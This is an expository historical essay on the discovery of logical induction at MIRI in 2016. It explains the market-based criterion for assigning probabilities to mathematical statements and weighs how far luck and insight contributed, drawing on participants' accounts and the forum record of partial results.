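# Luck, insight and counterfactual history in the discovery of logical induction

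## What logical induction is, and what it means to ask whether its discovery was lucky

Logical induction is a mathematical theory of how a reasoner with limited computing time should assign probabilities to statements of logic and mathematics. Five researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published it in September 2016. Their paper, *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016), treats the reasoner's probabilities as market prices and requires that no fast trading program be able to make unlimited money from them at limited risk. This one requirement implies many properties that philosophers and logicians had been asking for since at least 1950. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents the theory as one answer to how an agent should rate statements it has neither proved nor disproved.

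### Uncertainty about settled facts

Hardly anyone can name the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) points out that most people who think about it would give each of the ten possible values a probability of about 1/10, even though nothing about the digit is random. This is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about a statement whose truth someone could work out in principle but has not worked out yet. It differs from uncertainty about the physical world because thinking alone can reduce it. Andrew Critch, one of Garrabrant's four coauthors, illustrated the difference in seminar slides on their work. The probability that a ten-sided die will show a 7 stays at 10% however long one thinks, while the probability that the tenth digit of √10 is a 7 is 10% after a minute, 1% after a day of work and eventually 0%.

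Standard probability theory does not allow for the √10 case. It requires that if A implies B, B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is in fact a 7. Then "1+1=2" implies "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7", because in formal logic a true statement follows from any premise. A reasoner who obeys the law must therefore be at least as sure of the digit as of 1+1=2. Yuan extends the argument to every theorem, however long its proof. Probabilities that respect logic treat equivalent statements alike, and every theorem is equivalent to a trivial truth, so every theorem gets probability 1 from the start. Such a reasoner could not become more certain of a theorem by working out its proof.

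### From Dutch books to the criterion

The market idea descends from an old argument for ordinary probability theory. A Dutch book is a set of bets, priced at a person's own stated probabilities, that together guarantee that person a loss. Someone who gives a statement 40% and its negation 40% should be willing to sell two tickets at 40 cents each, one paying $1 if the statement is true and the other $1 if it is false. A bookmaker who buys both spends 80 cents and collects a dollar whatever happens. A bookmaker can find a sure win against anyone whose probabilities break the laws of probability. Frank Ramsey, in work published in 1931, and Bruno de Finetti, in 1937, used such arguments to support those laws.

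In mathematics the argument demands too much. A bookmaker who has a proof that the reasoner lacks can pay 60 cents for a bet on the theorem and be certain of collecting a dollar, so only a reasoner who already knows every theorem is safe. The philosophers Ian Hacking (in 1967) and Ellery Eells (in 1990) called for a weaker condition. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) describe their criterion as such a weakening in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*. The bookmaker has to be a fast program, and the reasoner fails only if such a program can keep winning without limit while its possible losses stay limited, so a single sure win is allowed.

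The exact statement takes a few definitions. A market is a computable sequence of price lists P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, one per day. The price on day n of a share in the sentence φ is Pₙ(φ), a rational number between 0 and 1. The share is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. A deductive process is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences, D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ D₃ and so on. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for whole numbers) with a proof of at most n characters, so theorems appear gradually.

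A trader is a sequence of strategies T₁, T₂, T₃, …. Each Tₙ turns the prices through day n into an order to buy and sell shares at day n's prices. The order must vary continuously with the prices, because the existence proof relies on this. The trader is efficient if a program can write out Tₙ in a number of steps polynomial in n.

It remains to say what a trader's holdings are worth before the facts are in. Call a truth assignment W plausible on day n if it makes everything in Dₙ true and respects "and", "or" and "not". W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) is then the trader's cash plus the value of its shares if W is how things are. The trader exploits the market if the set of all these values,

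{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n ≥ 1, W plausible on day n },

has a lower bound but no upper bound. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a given deductive process, if no efficient trader exploits it. The authors call such a market a logical inductor.

Their simplest example is a market that prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents for ever. A trader buys one share a day. If the deductive process releases the theorem on day t, the trader has had at most 50 cents times t at risk, and gains 50 cents a day from then on. The definition also covers subtler errors. Suppose that "φ or ψ" is provable but neither φ nor ψ is, and that a trader spends $5 on ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents. Once the deductive process releases "φ or ψ", every plausible truth assignment values the shares at $10 or more, although neither sentence will ever pay out. The lower bound rules out some profitable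 strategies. A trader that buys and resells 10 shares at a profit, then 100, then 1,000, earns on each round but does not exploit the market, because its possible losses grow without limit.

### What the authors proved

The main theorem is that for any deductive process there is a computable market that satisfies the criterion. The other theorems establish properties that every such market must have. Their proofs follow the same pattern of assuming that the prices lack some good property, describing an efficient trader who would profit as a result, and concluding that the market is not a logical inductor.

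The price of each sentence must converge, because if it swung forever between a low value and a high one, a trader could keep profiting by buying low and selling high. By a similar argument, the limiting prices must obey the laws of probability and logic, a property called limit coherence.

The results about finite times are more striking. Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … be theorems that a fast program can write down but that take enormously long to prove. For example, φₙ might say that a certain very slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n, where this is true for every n but has no general proof. In a logical inductor, the price of φₙ on day n tends to 1, however long after day n the proof arrives. For statements that look random to any fast program, such as claims that extremely remote digits of π are 7s, the price tends to the true frequency, here 10%. If the price kept falling to 9%, a trader could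 buy each time, win on about a tenth of the shares and profit on average. Logical inductors also learn to assign accurate probabilities to claims about their own current probabilities.

Before 2016 nobody could say with confidence what a solution to logical uncertainty would look like. Researchers worked from desiderata, properties that a good solution should intuitively have. Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 of them from the literature.

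| No. | Desideratum | In plain words | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computable approximability | A program can produce and refine the probabilities | Design target |
| 2 | Coherence in the limit | With unlimited time the probabilities obey logic | Follows |
| 3 | Approximate coherence | They come close to doing so much earlier | Follows |
| 4 | Learning of statistical patterns | A remote digit of π is a 7 with probability 10% | Follows |
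| 5 | Calibration | Of statements rated 80%, about 80% are true | Follows |
| 6 | Non-dogmatism | No certainty without proof or disproof | Follows |
| 7 | Uniform non-dogmatism | Every consistent theory that a program can list keeps some probability | Follows |
| 8 | Universal inductivity | In the limit, predictions rival those of an idealized universal predictor | Follows |
| 9 | Approximate Bayesianism | Conditional probabilities roughly obey Bayes' theorem | Follows |
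| 10 | Introspection | A reasoner who knows something knows that she knows it | Follows |
| 11 | Self-trust | The reasoner expects her later beliefs to be more accurate | Follows |
| 12 | Approximate inexploitability | No Dutch book works in practice | Design target |
| 13 | Gaifman inductivity | Seeing all the instances of a general claim brings certainty of the claim | Incompatible with 1 and 2 |
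| 14 | Efficiency | The method runs fast enough to use | Fails |
| 15 | Decision rationality | Effort goes to the questions that matter for a decision | Fails |
| 16 | Counterpossible questions | Sensible answers to "what if this theorem were false?" | Unclear |
| 17 | Use of old evidence | A new theory gains credit for explaining known facts | Unclear |

The algorithm satisfies the first twelve, though the team designed it for only two, numbers 1 and 12. They take this as evidence that the criterion captures part of what good reasoning about logic is, much as the Dutch book argument supports probability theory by deriving many laws from one requirement. The inference seems fair, with two qualifications. First, "designed for" describes the logic of the finished theory, but the team had spent most of its time on numbers 2, 3 and 4 and reached number 12 late. Second, "satisfies" is sometimes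 generous, as the team acknowledges. Calibration, for example, can look abysmal for long stretches when true and false statements arrive in ever longer runs that no fast program can predict.

No method could have met the whole list, since numbers 1, 2 and 13 contradict one another. In a related result, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) found in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* that various natural ways of assigning probabilities to a language rich enough for arithmetic give probabilities that no program can compute, and that weakening them in the most natural way does not restore computability. Logical induction requires only a program whose probabilities improve day by day towards a limit that they never have to reach.

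### What the theory lacks

"Logical Induction" calls its algorithm "a theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical account", and the algorithm runs far too slowly to use. Its guarantees also come without useful deadlines, and better engineering can't supply them. Suppose a program could name, for any sentence, the day by which the price must be close to 1 if the sentence is a theorem. One could then search for a proof while watching the price. Either a proof would turn up or, since the price of an unprovable sentence settles below 1, the price would at some point miss its deadline, which would show that no proof exists. This procedure would decide whether any given sentence is provable, which is known to be impossible for any program.

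The theory also offers no way to choose what to think about. One cannot tell a logical inductor to concentrate on Goldbach's conjecture. David Corfield, who has written a book on the philosophy of mathematics, complained of this in the comments under Yuan's post. He thought that the sources of a mathematician's reasoned degree of belief in a conjecture, above all the sense that two fields are analogous, were among the most interesting parts of the subject. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, another of the five authors, replied that a logical inductor will pick up any analogy that amounts to a correlation between two series of statements that a fast program can write down. Mike Shulman doubted that many of the analogies mathematicians care about take that form, and Benson-Tilsen agreed.

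### The people and the institute

Scott Garrabrant, the primary author, has a doctorate in mathematics from UCLA, where he applied theoretical computer science to counting problems. Benson-Tilsen, a mathematics graduate of the University of Chicago, worked on the paper before he joined MIRI full time in June 2017, according to MIRI's *Our Team* page. Nate Soares had been a software engineer at Google, wrote most of MIRI's mathematical research agenda, and was MIRI's executive director by 2016. Jessica Taylor was a research fellow and the primary author of a separate agenda on machine learning, according to *Ask MIRI Anything (AMA)*, a public question session from 2016. Critch, also at MIRI, presented the algorithm to the University of Pennsylvania's logic seminar in November 2016.

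Abram Demski and Benya Fallenstein matter to the story, though neither is an author of the 2016 paper. Demski, who did doctoral work in computer science at the University of Southern California, published a way of assigning probabilities to logical sentences in 2012, and the 2016 paper builds on his framework. Fallenstein studied mathematics in Vienna, attended four MIRI workshops before joining the staff (MIRI 2014), and worked there on models of logical uncertainty. The authors thank both, along with eleven other individuals and the members of several discussion groups.

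Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. By its own account, MIRI concentrated from 2013 to 2018 on mathematical problems that it thought relevant to keeping advanced AI in line with human values. It ran workshops for researchers from different backgrounds and, through a program called MIRIx, paid for groups elsewhere to run their own. It has since lost confidence that such research will succeed in time and now campaigns for a halt to AI development.

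### Luck, insight and counterfactuals

Asking whether the discovery was lucky raises several questions at once. Luck here means an event that the outcome depended on and that the team neither planned nor had reason to expect. It may be a matter of circumstances, especially whom one meets. For example, two people with the same unusual question may live in the same city or never hear of each other. It may also be a matter of timing, as when a colleague proves a useful lemma in the month someone needs it rather than a year later. Insight means a step that other people with the same materials did not take, so crediting someone with insight requires knowing what materials others had.

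In practice these overlap. MIRI held workshops and paid for MIRIx groups so that people with shared interests would meet. A fruitful meeting at one of them was therefore partly planned, even if nobody could have predicted which meeting it would be. An insight can also depend partly on timing, when it comes to someone who happens to be working on two half-solved problems at once.

Many of the ideas behind logical induction were in print long before 2016. Garrabrant and colleagues name the Dutch book arguments as a key inspiration, and they also credit a 2013 essay in which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that questions about logical uncertainty need computational complexity theory. By 2016, Hacking's call for a weaker Dutch book condition was almost fifty years old. This makes it somewhat more plausible that the last step came from insight than from privileged access to ideas,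 but the evidence is limited because a 2016 bibliography doesn't show what anyone had read by 2014.

To say that luck mattered is to say that things would have gone differently without it, which means little until someone specifies which events to remove and what to put in their place. For example, we could keep the money, the workshops and everyone except Demski, and ask whether the rest would have reached the criterion by the end of 2018. The answer may be different for a team without Fallenstein or without Taylor. We could also remove knowledge rather than people, by imagining a group just as strong in logic in which nobody had come across online learning, the branch of machine learning where a forecaster repeatedly predicts, sees the outcome and adjusts.

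The alternative also has to specify what would count as the same discovery. Garrabrant and colleagues note that traders don't have to be defined by polynomial time. Restricting them to linear time would give a weaker market by the same method, and several other definitions would also work. For the purposes of this history, a rival who arrived at one of those variants would have found logical induction. Finding a computable method that is only coherent in the limit would not count, since Demski already had one in 2012.

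## What the participants say about the discovery

The fullest account is Garrabrant's *History of the Development of Logical Induction* (2018), which he posted on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and artificial intelligence, because people had asked him several times how the theory came about. The post lists dated entries from June 2013 to February 2016 and covers the next six months in a few sentences. The other accounts are shorter and older. Soares briefly discussed the discovery in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016), a reply to a funder's reviewers. Several of his colleagues mentioned it a month later in MIRI's public question session.

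### Los Angeles, 2013 and 2014

Garrabrant begins with his first LessWrong post, from June 2013, which asked how to merge several probabilities for the same event into one. A reasoner might need to do this after giving different probabilities to two facts and then discovering that they are logically equivalent. Garrabrant isn't sure he had this use in mind when he wrote the post, but he is sure he thought of it within the following year.

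This led to a proposal for assigning probabilities to the sentences of a mathematical theory. The procedure finds a set of sentences whose probabilities should add up to 1 but don't, shifts those probabilities towards that total, and repeats. For example, if a statement and its negation both have a probability of 40%, the procedure raises both. He conjectured that the probabilities would converge to a particular distribution.

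In December 2013 Garrabrant described the proposal to Demski, whom he took for "just a smart person at my local Less Wrong meet up". Demski told him at some point that it was either wrong or equivalent to Demski's own proposal for the same problem. Garrabrant writes that Demski was right and had the better proposal. He also writes that he "got very lucky", because Demski turned out to be "almost the only person" trying to do the same thing.

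Garrabrant's meeting with Demski is the only part of the story he calls lucky. LessWrong meetups attract people who like to argue about probability, so two people with this interest who lived in the same city had a fair chance of meeting at one. That they lived in the same city looks more like chance, if hardly anyone else in the world was working on the question. Garrabrant does not say what would have happened if they hadn't met. Demski had published his method in 2012, so Garrabrant could have found it by reading. He would then have learned, probably later, that someone had a better proposal, but he would not have gained a collaborator who lived nearby. The meeting saved him time, but his remark doesn't settle whether the discovery depended on it.

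The two of them tried to prove Garrabrant's conjecture, and in April 2014 they started the first MIRIx group, in Los Angeles, to work on logical uncertainty. Garrabrant had not yet been in touch with MIRI, even to apply for a workshop, "because I was dumb". At some point they realized that the proposal was bad. What made them drop it was that learning "A implies B" could drastically lower the probability of B. Ordinary conditional probability rules this out. Whenever B is true, "A implies B" is true as well, so

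P(B | A implies B) = P(B) / P(A implies B) ≥ P(B).

If A and B are independent and each has probability 1/2, then "A implies B" has probability 3/4, and learning that it is true raises the probability of B from 1/2 to 2/3. Under Garrabrant's proposal, learning the same thing could greatly lower the probability of B.

They still went to MIRI in August 2014 and presented the idea they had given up on. They talked with Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, a frequent collaborator of the institute. At some point they discussed giving probability 1/10 to the claim that a very late digit of π is 0. Garrabrant says that "soon after that" he proposed a new project to the Los Angeles group, the Benford test. He wanted an algorithm that would find the right frequency for any series of statements whose truth looks random to fast programs. His example was the first digit of numbers too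 large to compute, where the probability of a 1 should be log₁₀ 2, or about 30%.

The order of events suggests that the conversation gave Garrabrant the project, though he doesn't say so explicitly. If it did, he got an important problem from a visit to discuss a dead proposal.

### Two requirements at once, 2015

The group worked on the Benford test for about six months and repeatedly failed. In March 2015 Garrabrant found an algorithm that passed, which he describes as "really hacky and ugly". He knew writing it up would be a chore, so he asked MIRI for a summer job turning it into a paper. MIRI hired him as a contractor instead.

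He went to his first MIRI workshop in May 2015. The schedule set aside time for writing posts on the institute's research forum, and writing them became a major way he kept himself motivated. Around then he noticed a flaw in his algorithm. The probability it gave to a single sentence did not obviously converge over time. He adjusted the framework to fit both Demski's method and his own. He then had one algorithm that did well on random-looking sentences and another that converged, and he set out to find one that did both. One hope was that such an algorithm would have to be less hacky than the one he had.

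In July, at MIRI's first summer fellows program, Garrabrant defined inductive coherence, a stronger form of limit coherence, as a stepping stone. He had no algorithm for it, but a couple of months later Fallenstein showed that a modified version of Demski's method achieved it. In November, at a seminar in Berkeley, Garrabrant presented a cleaner way to pass the Benford test using sleeping experts, which are hypotheses that don't have to make predictions every day. He joined MIRI full time in December and around then wrote down a stronger version of the test that his own algorithm failed. In January 2016 he found a way to pass that version too, using a lemma Taylor had proved for a separate project.

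Taylor proved the lemma for another purpose, so the timing looks lucky for Garrabrant, though he doesn't call it lucky. He had just joined an institute where a small research staff worked on neighboring problems, and one benefit of such a place is that researchers can use results their colleagues proved for other reasons.

### The walk to work

In February 2016, while walking to work, Garrabrant noticed that both of his requirements were special cases of a single one, an observation he calls the linchpin. The single requirement is that no gambler who sees the probabilities each day, bets only when he wants to and starts with finite wealth should be able to reach infinite returns. One type of gambler can exploit probabilities that fail the Benford test, and another can exploit probabilities that are not coherent in the limit. Garrabrant did not yet know that any market could satisfy this requirement.

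Garrabrant writes that he was very excited and knew he was probably about to reach his goal of the past ten months or so. He told Demski and everyone at the MIRI office. Taylor was the first to point out that they could use continuity, as MIRI researchers had done with an earlier construction, reflective oracles. The same day, she and Garrabrant showed that there is a market that no gambler with continuous bets can exploit, and that such gamblers are enough to enforce both requirements. Garrabrant writes, "At this point the meat of logical induction is done".

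The team spent the next six months cleaning up the theory. The algorithm hardly needed improving, because the first one that met both requirements already had basically all the properties in the final paper. For much of that time they weren't sure they wanted to make the result public. This is consistent with a list of the results under review that a program officer at the funder sent Soares before the reviews began. One entry reads only "Secret result", with a note restricting it to two readers. That may well have been logical induction, though neither man identifies it. In *Ask MIRI Anything (AMA)*, Soares said he had come to think that the team spent too long on the paper and could have written less, and faster.

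The walk has a second source. In that session someone asked how many hours MIRI's staff worked. Malo Bourgon, the chief operating officer, answered that he put little weight on the hours researchers log, since ideas also come in the shower or at the gym. He added as a "fun fact" that "Scott came up with logical induction on his walk to work." Bourgon wrote this eight months after the event and almost two years before Garrabrant published his history, so Garrabrant did not misremember or embellish the walk in 2018. Bourgon presumably heard the story from Garrabrant, though, so his comment shows only that Garrabrant was already telling it by then. Bourgon also leaves out that Garrabrant arrived at the office with only a definition. The proof that something satisfies it came later that day, and Taylor had the idea that made the proof work.

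The walk is weak evidence that the discovery came from luck or inspiration. Psychologists use the term incubation for the idea that a problem can become easier after time away from it, and they test for it by comparing people who took a break with people who kept working. Garrabrant's walk offers no such comparison, because nobody knows what he would have thought of at his desk that morning. He had been pursuing the goal for most of a year and had cleared an important obstacle the month before. Someone that absorbed in a problem will think about it in many places, and a commute is one of the likelier ones. People are also more likely to repeat a story about an idea that came on a walk than about one that came at a whiteboard, and Bourgon told this one as a fun fact.

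### What Taylor and Soares said in 2016

Taylor gave her account in the same session, in answer to a question about what makes an ideal MIRI researcher. She wrote that researchers on logical uncertainty started from a vague problem about reasoning well with uncertain mathematical statements. They turned some of their thoughts into formal desiderata and algorithms, which led to intermediate possibility and impossibility results, and eventually found a way to satisfy many of the desiderata at once. She describes formalization research without mentioning a walk, a chance meeting or any names. She also leaves out her own contributions, the January lemma and the continuity idea, which are known from Garrabrant's history.

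Soares discussed the discovery in replies to two reviewers in September. The first external reviewer of "Inductive Coherence" had written that MIRI's researchers were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities". Soares replied that the institute deliberately looked at questions that fit badly into established fields, and that its most interesting findings came from "picking low-hanging fruit on strange branches". His first example was logical induction. The team had one paper with a strange view of probabilistic logic and another that barely fitted into online learning, and "having both in hand led us to" the new theory. To the other reviewer, he conceded that neither paper was particularly compelling on its own. He wrote that the simple ways of meeting each requirement, surprisingly, seemed incompatible, and that later attempts to combine their advantages led to the more general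 theory.

MIRI announced the two papers on April 21, 2016, about two months after the walk, so dating the discovery by publication would put it too late. Soares's statement agrees with Garrabrant's chronology only if "in hand" refers to the results rather than the finished papers. That is a natural reading, since Fallenstein had her result by the autumn of 2015, and the second paper is very likely the one Garrabrant and Taylor started writing in January.

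The two accounts also differ on the order of events. As Soares tells it, the team had two results and then tried to combine them. In Garrabrant's version the wish to combine came first, in about May 2015, when all he had was a clumsy algorithm and Demski's older method. He defined inductive coherence as a subgoal of that plan, and he strengthened the Benford test in a direction that he thought would bring it closer to limit coherence. It was partly luck that the two results belonged together if Soares's order is right, whereas Garrabrant's order implies that he had shaped them to fit. Garrabrant was closer to the work and gives far more detail, so his order is more reliable, though he may have tidied it up in retrospect. Soares was a coauthor of both papers and was defending them to unimpressed reviewers, which gave him a reason to stress what the papers had led to.

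A month later Soares told the story differently again. In 2015 he had named five big open problems and said he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of them within five years. "Scott Garrabrant then promptly developed logical induction", he wrote in *Ask MIRI Anything (AMA)*, which he counted as serious progress on two or maybe three of the five. "Promptly" is accurate if measured from Soares's list, but Garrabrant had already been thinking about logical uncertainty for about two years by then.

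Soares added that the result had raised his confidence in MIRI's mathematical intuitions and in its way of approaching big vague problems. In February 2016, the month of the walk, he had said that he would have lost confidence in MIRI's approach after five years without a result of this caliber, and he admitted that in 2015 such a failure had seemed a real possibility. Because he had committed himself in advance, the success is some evidence for the approach. But it is only one success, and an early result that its sponsors had not been confident of getting could also have been luck. Soares was also writing during MIRI's most ambitious fundraiser to date, when it was more useful to the institute to credit its method than luck.

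The participants credit the discovery differently. Only Garrabrant mentions luck, and only for the meeting with Demski. He is also the only one who records how long the failures lasted, and he gives his colleagues the most credit. He credits Demski with the better early proposal, Fallenstein with the algorithm for inductive coherence, and Taylor with both a lemma and the idea that completed the theory. Taylor credits a procedure. In September Soares credited the combination of two results, and in October he credited Garrabrant personally and MIRI's method.

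### Where the betting came from

None of them explains why Garrabrant thought of gamblers. He describes his goals in terms of frequencies and convergence until February 2016, when he introduces a gambler with finite starting wealth in one entry. A reader commenting on the post asked how important Dutch book theorems had been in suggesting the market idea, since this seemed "the most 'non sequitur' part of the story".

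The next line in the discussion, "I predict somewhere between 'very' and 'crucially' important," should carry almost no weight, because Garrabrant probably did not write it. If he did, it is direct testimony that the Dutch book tradition led him to the idea. But people predict things they don't know, and he would have had no need to predict a fact about his own thinking. The number of comments also suggests that someone else wrote the line. Five short remarks appear under the post, but LessWrong's index of posts on logical induction counts four comments, so two of the remarks must belong to one comment, unless the count was out of date. The likeliest pair is the question and the prediction, in which case the reader was guessing at the answer before Garrabrant could give one.

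The 2016 paper is a firmer source. In its abstract, Garrabrant and his coauthors motivate the criterion with analogies from stock trading and note that it strongly resembles the condition that rules out Dutch books. But they were introducing a finished theory to readers who knew that literature, and such introductions present ideas in the order that is easiest to follow. The abstract is compatible with Garrabrant having had Dutch books in mind on the walk, and also with the team having seen the full extent of the parallel during the six months of cleaning up. Garrabrant does not mention Dutch books in the text of his history.

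He does mention something else that may have helped. His algorithm of November 2015 used hypotheses that could sleep on some days, which he says is "pretty close" to what goes on in logical induction. He also noticed that month that in a related framework each hypothesis has access to the overall distribution, so it can avoid being "on the hook" on a given day by deferring to the average. The gambler of February is similar, since he also sees the overall probabilities and can stay out when he has nothing to gain.

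Garrabrant had spent the winter working with sleeping experts, so the step to gamblers may have been much shorter for him than it looks to a reader. He may have asked what his two requirements had in common, pictured in each case an expert who knows better than the average, and realized that such an expert could make money. This is conjecture, since he has not described his thinking that way. It would explain why he saw no need to account for a step that struck at least one reader as coming from nowhere. It is also compatible with Dutch books having played a part, since people in this field had long ago learned from them to think of a probability as a price.

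### Memory and hindsight

Almost all the evidence about the period before 2016 comes from one participant, who wrote after the theory had succeeded and up to five years after the events. He admits he can't remember exactly which parts of an idea he wrote up in June 2014 he already had in 2013, and he dates several events only as "at some point".

He also got the date of the central event wrong. A reader commented that the linchpin discovery was "probably February 2016", and the reply was "fixed". The "probably" suggests that the reader had worked out the date from the entries around it, and the mistake may have been only a mistyped year. The corrected date fits the rest of the story. It falls about nine months after the goal of May 2015, a gap Garrabrant remembered as "roughly the last 10 months", and about six months before the team finished the paper.

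The order of events is more trustworthy than the dates, because many of the steps could not have happened in another order. Garrabrant could not have strengthened the Benford test before he posed it, or tried to combine two algorithms before he had both. The credit he gives to others is believable because most of it reduces his own share, and because the people he credits were colleagues who could have corrected him.

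Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once one knows it, is a bigger worry where Garrabrant describes what he expected. He reports thinking that inductive coherence would help and that the stronger Benford test was a move in the right direction, and hoping that a combined method would be less hacky. All three expectations came true. He may well have held them, but people looking back from a success remember their good guesses more easily than their bad ones. His account of the morning of the walk is less exposed to this bias. He says he knew at once that he was probably close to his goal, and he told everyone at the office about his idea before the proof, which came the same day, could show that it worked.

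Before May 2015, Garrabrant's history includes a proposal that he and Demski abandoned and half a year of failed attempts. After that, every entry is a step forward. Nine months of mathematical research without a discarded idea would be remarkable, so he more likely left the discarded ideas out because they led nowhere. His history therefore makes those months look more direct than they probably were, and gives little sense of how many times he could have taken a different direction.

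## The dated record of partial results, 2014 to 2016

Garrabrant and his colleagues wrote up much of the work as they did it, on MIRI's research forum and, from October 2015, in papers. What they wrote before February 2016 is free of hindsight, because nobody yet knew that the theory existed, and it includes some of the failed approaches that Garrabrant's 2018 history omits. Some of the forum's date stamps may show when he edited or moved a post rather than when he first wrote it, since the introduction to his main series of posts is stamped 24 August 2015, a day later than posts that continue the series.

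### Demski's prior and its revision

Demski's 2012 method assigns a probability to every logical sentence by building theories at random. It starts with some axioms, such as those of Peano arithmetic, and repeatedly draws a random sentence, with short sentences more likely than long ones. It adds the sentence to the theory if it is consistent with everything accepted so far, and discards it otherwise. Repeating this forever produces a theory that contains either each sentence or its negation, and the prior probability of φ is the chance that φ ends up in that theory. Since every possible outcome is a consistent theory, theorems get probability 1, contradictions get 0, and P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ) for any two sentences.

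No program can run the procedure exactly, because no program can always tell whether a set of sentences is consistent. But a program can approximate it by searching for contradictions with increasing time limits. In 2013, Marcus Hutter and colleagues proposed a prior that Garrabrant and colleagues call quite desirable, but unlike Demski's, it cannot be approximated by any program.

Work on Demski's prior continued after the Los Angeles group gave up Garrabrant's proposal in 2014. The prior is updated by ordinary conditioning, under which learning "A implies B" can't lower the probability of B, so it does not share the proposal's flaw. In August 2015, Garrabrant's forum series *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* described a revised version, which it credited to Fallenstein, Demski and Garrabrant and dated to "last year". The revised procedure draws random computer programs instead of sentences.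 Each program prints a possibly infinite list of sentences, and the procedure accepts or rejects the whole list.

*Why the Modified Demski Prior is Better than the Original* explains the advantage with a program T that prints only tautologies, some of which take a very long time to prove. The revised procedure will eventually draw T. No consistent set of sentences can contradict anything T prints, so from then on the procedure accepts all of T's output, including sentences it has not yet proved. The original procedure could do something similar by accepting the sentence "everything T prints is true", but it may already have drawn its negation by chance.

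### Inductive coherence

Limit coherence does not constrain the probabilities on any particular day. A method could give arbitrary probabilities to a claim about a long computation until the computation finishes, then switch to 0 or 1, and still be coherent in the limit. *Uniform Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016), the first version of their paper on inductive coherence, requires more. If a fast program can identify a pattern in what is provable, the probabilities have to respect that pattern soon after, however long the proofs are.

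Let Mₙ(φ) be the probability of φ on day n, and let all the sequences below be ones that a program can print in polynomial time. The definition has three conditions:

1. Mₙ(⊥) tends to 0, where ⊥ is a fixed contradiction.
2. If each φₙ provably implies φₙ₊₁, then Mₙ(φₙ) converges.
3. If for every n it is provable that exactly one of φₙ, ψₙ and χₙ is true, then Mₙ(φₙ) + Mₙ(ψₙ) + Mₙ(χₙ) tends to 1.

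Most of the strength comes from the third condition. Suppose every φₙ is a theorem, and let ψₙ and χₙ both be ⊥. Exactly one of the three sentences is true, so their probabilities must sum to 1 in the limit. The two contradictions contribute nothing to that sum, so Mₙ(φₙ) tends to 1, even if the shortest proof of φₙ grows faster than exponentially with n. A fast program can also print a single sentence repeated forever, so inductive coherence implies limit coherence.

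In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, Garrabrant replaced a definition he had posted a couple of weeks earlier with a more general one, and asked as an open question whether anything satisfied it. The proof that the revised Demski prior does is in a post dated 23 August 2015, and Garrabrant credits it mainly to Fallenstein.

On day n the method considers 2ⁿ random programs, runs each for 2ⁿ steps and searches proofs of length up to 2ⁿ for contradictions. Let w be a program that prints the theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on. For any probability below 1, there is an N such that w appears among the first 2ᴺ draws with at least that probability. Theorems can't contradict a consistent set of sentences, so only an undetected inconsistency among the earlier draws could make the method reject w. Because there are finitely many earlier draws, a long enough search finds every inconsistency among them. After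 that the method accepts w's output, including φₙ, before it has a proof of φₙ.

If "last year" is accurate, the revised prior was about a year old when Garrabrant defined the property, so nobody designed the prior to satisfy it. His history leaves this out. Already having a suitable method was convenient, but it wasn't simply luck, since Garrabrant had helped develop the method and may have had its strengths in mind when he wrote the definition.

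### The Benford test

Inductive coherence concerns provable patterns, whereas the Benford test, which Garrabrant had proposed a year earlier, concerns statements that follow no pattern a fast program can find. His forum post on the test, also part of *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, uses the Ackermann numbers A(n), which begin 1, 4 and then a tower of more than seven trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below. Benford's law is the observation that in many collections of numbers the first digit is d with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d), which is about 0.301 for d = 1. A method passes if its probability for "the first digit of A(n) is 1" tends to this value as n grows, ignoring any n that is a power of 10. For those n, A(n) is also a power of 10, so its first digit is always 1.

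In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015) avoid the exception by using another fast-growing sequence, 3↑ⁿ3, whose terms are all powers of 3. The first two terms are 27 and 7,625,597,484,987. Garrabrant and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever know the first digit of the third.

A program could pass by having 0.301 written into it, so they also define a general test. They call a set of sentences an irreducible pattern with probability p if no fast program can pick out a subset in which the frequency of truths strays further from p than it would for coin flips. More exactly, there must be a constant c such that, for every program W of k bits, the fraction of truths among the first m sentences that W picks differs from p by less than

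c · k · √(log log m) / √m.

The bound shrinks as fast as the averages of coin flips converge, so a truly random sequence satisfies the definition with probability 1. A method passes the generalized test if its probabilities tend to p on every irreducible pattern. The first digits of these huge numbers very plausibly form such a pattern, but this is a conjecture.

### An approach that failed

*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* also records a failed attempt, which Garrabrant included because he found the failure surprising and instructive. The attempt adapts Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that predicts a sequence by weighing all the programs that reproduce the data so far, giving shorter ones more weight. The adapted version first determines the truth of as many early sentences as its time allows. It then draws random programs, favoring short ones, until one quickly reproduces all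 those answers. That program's output is its guess about the current sentence, which comes much later in the list.

The group had good reason to expect success. Any program that does badly on the Benford sentences can be patched to answer "yes" to them at random 30.1% of the time, leaving its other answers unchanged. The patch makes the program longer, which counts against it, but the patched program's advantage grows without limit as more Benford sentences come up, and should eventually outweigh the penalty for length.

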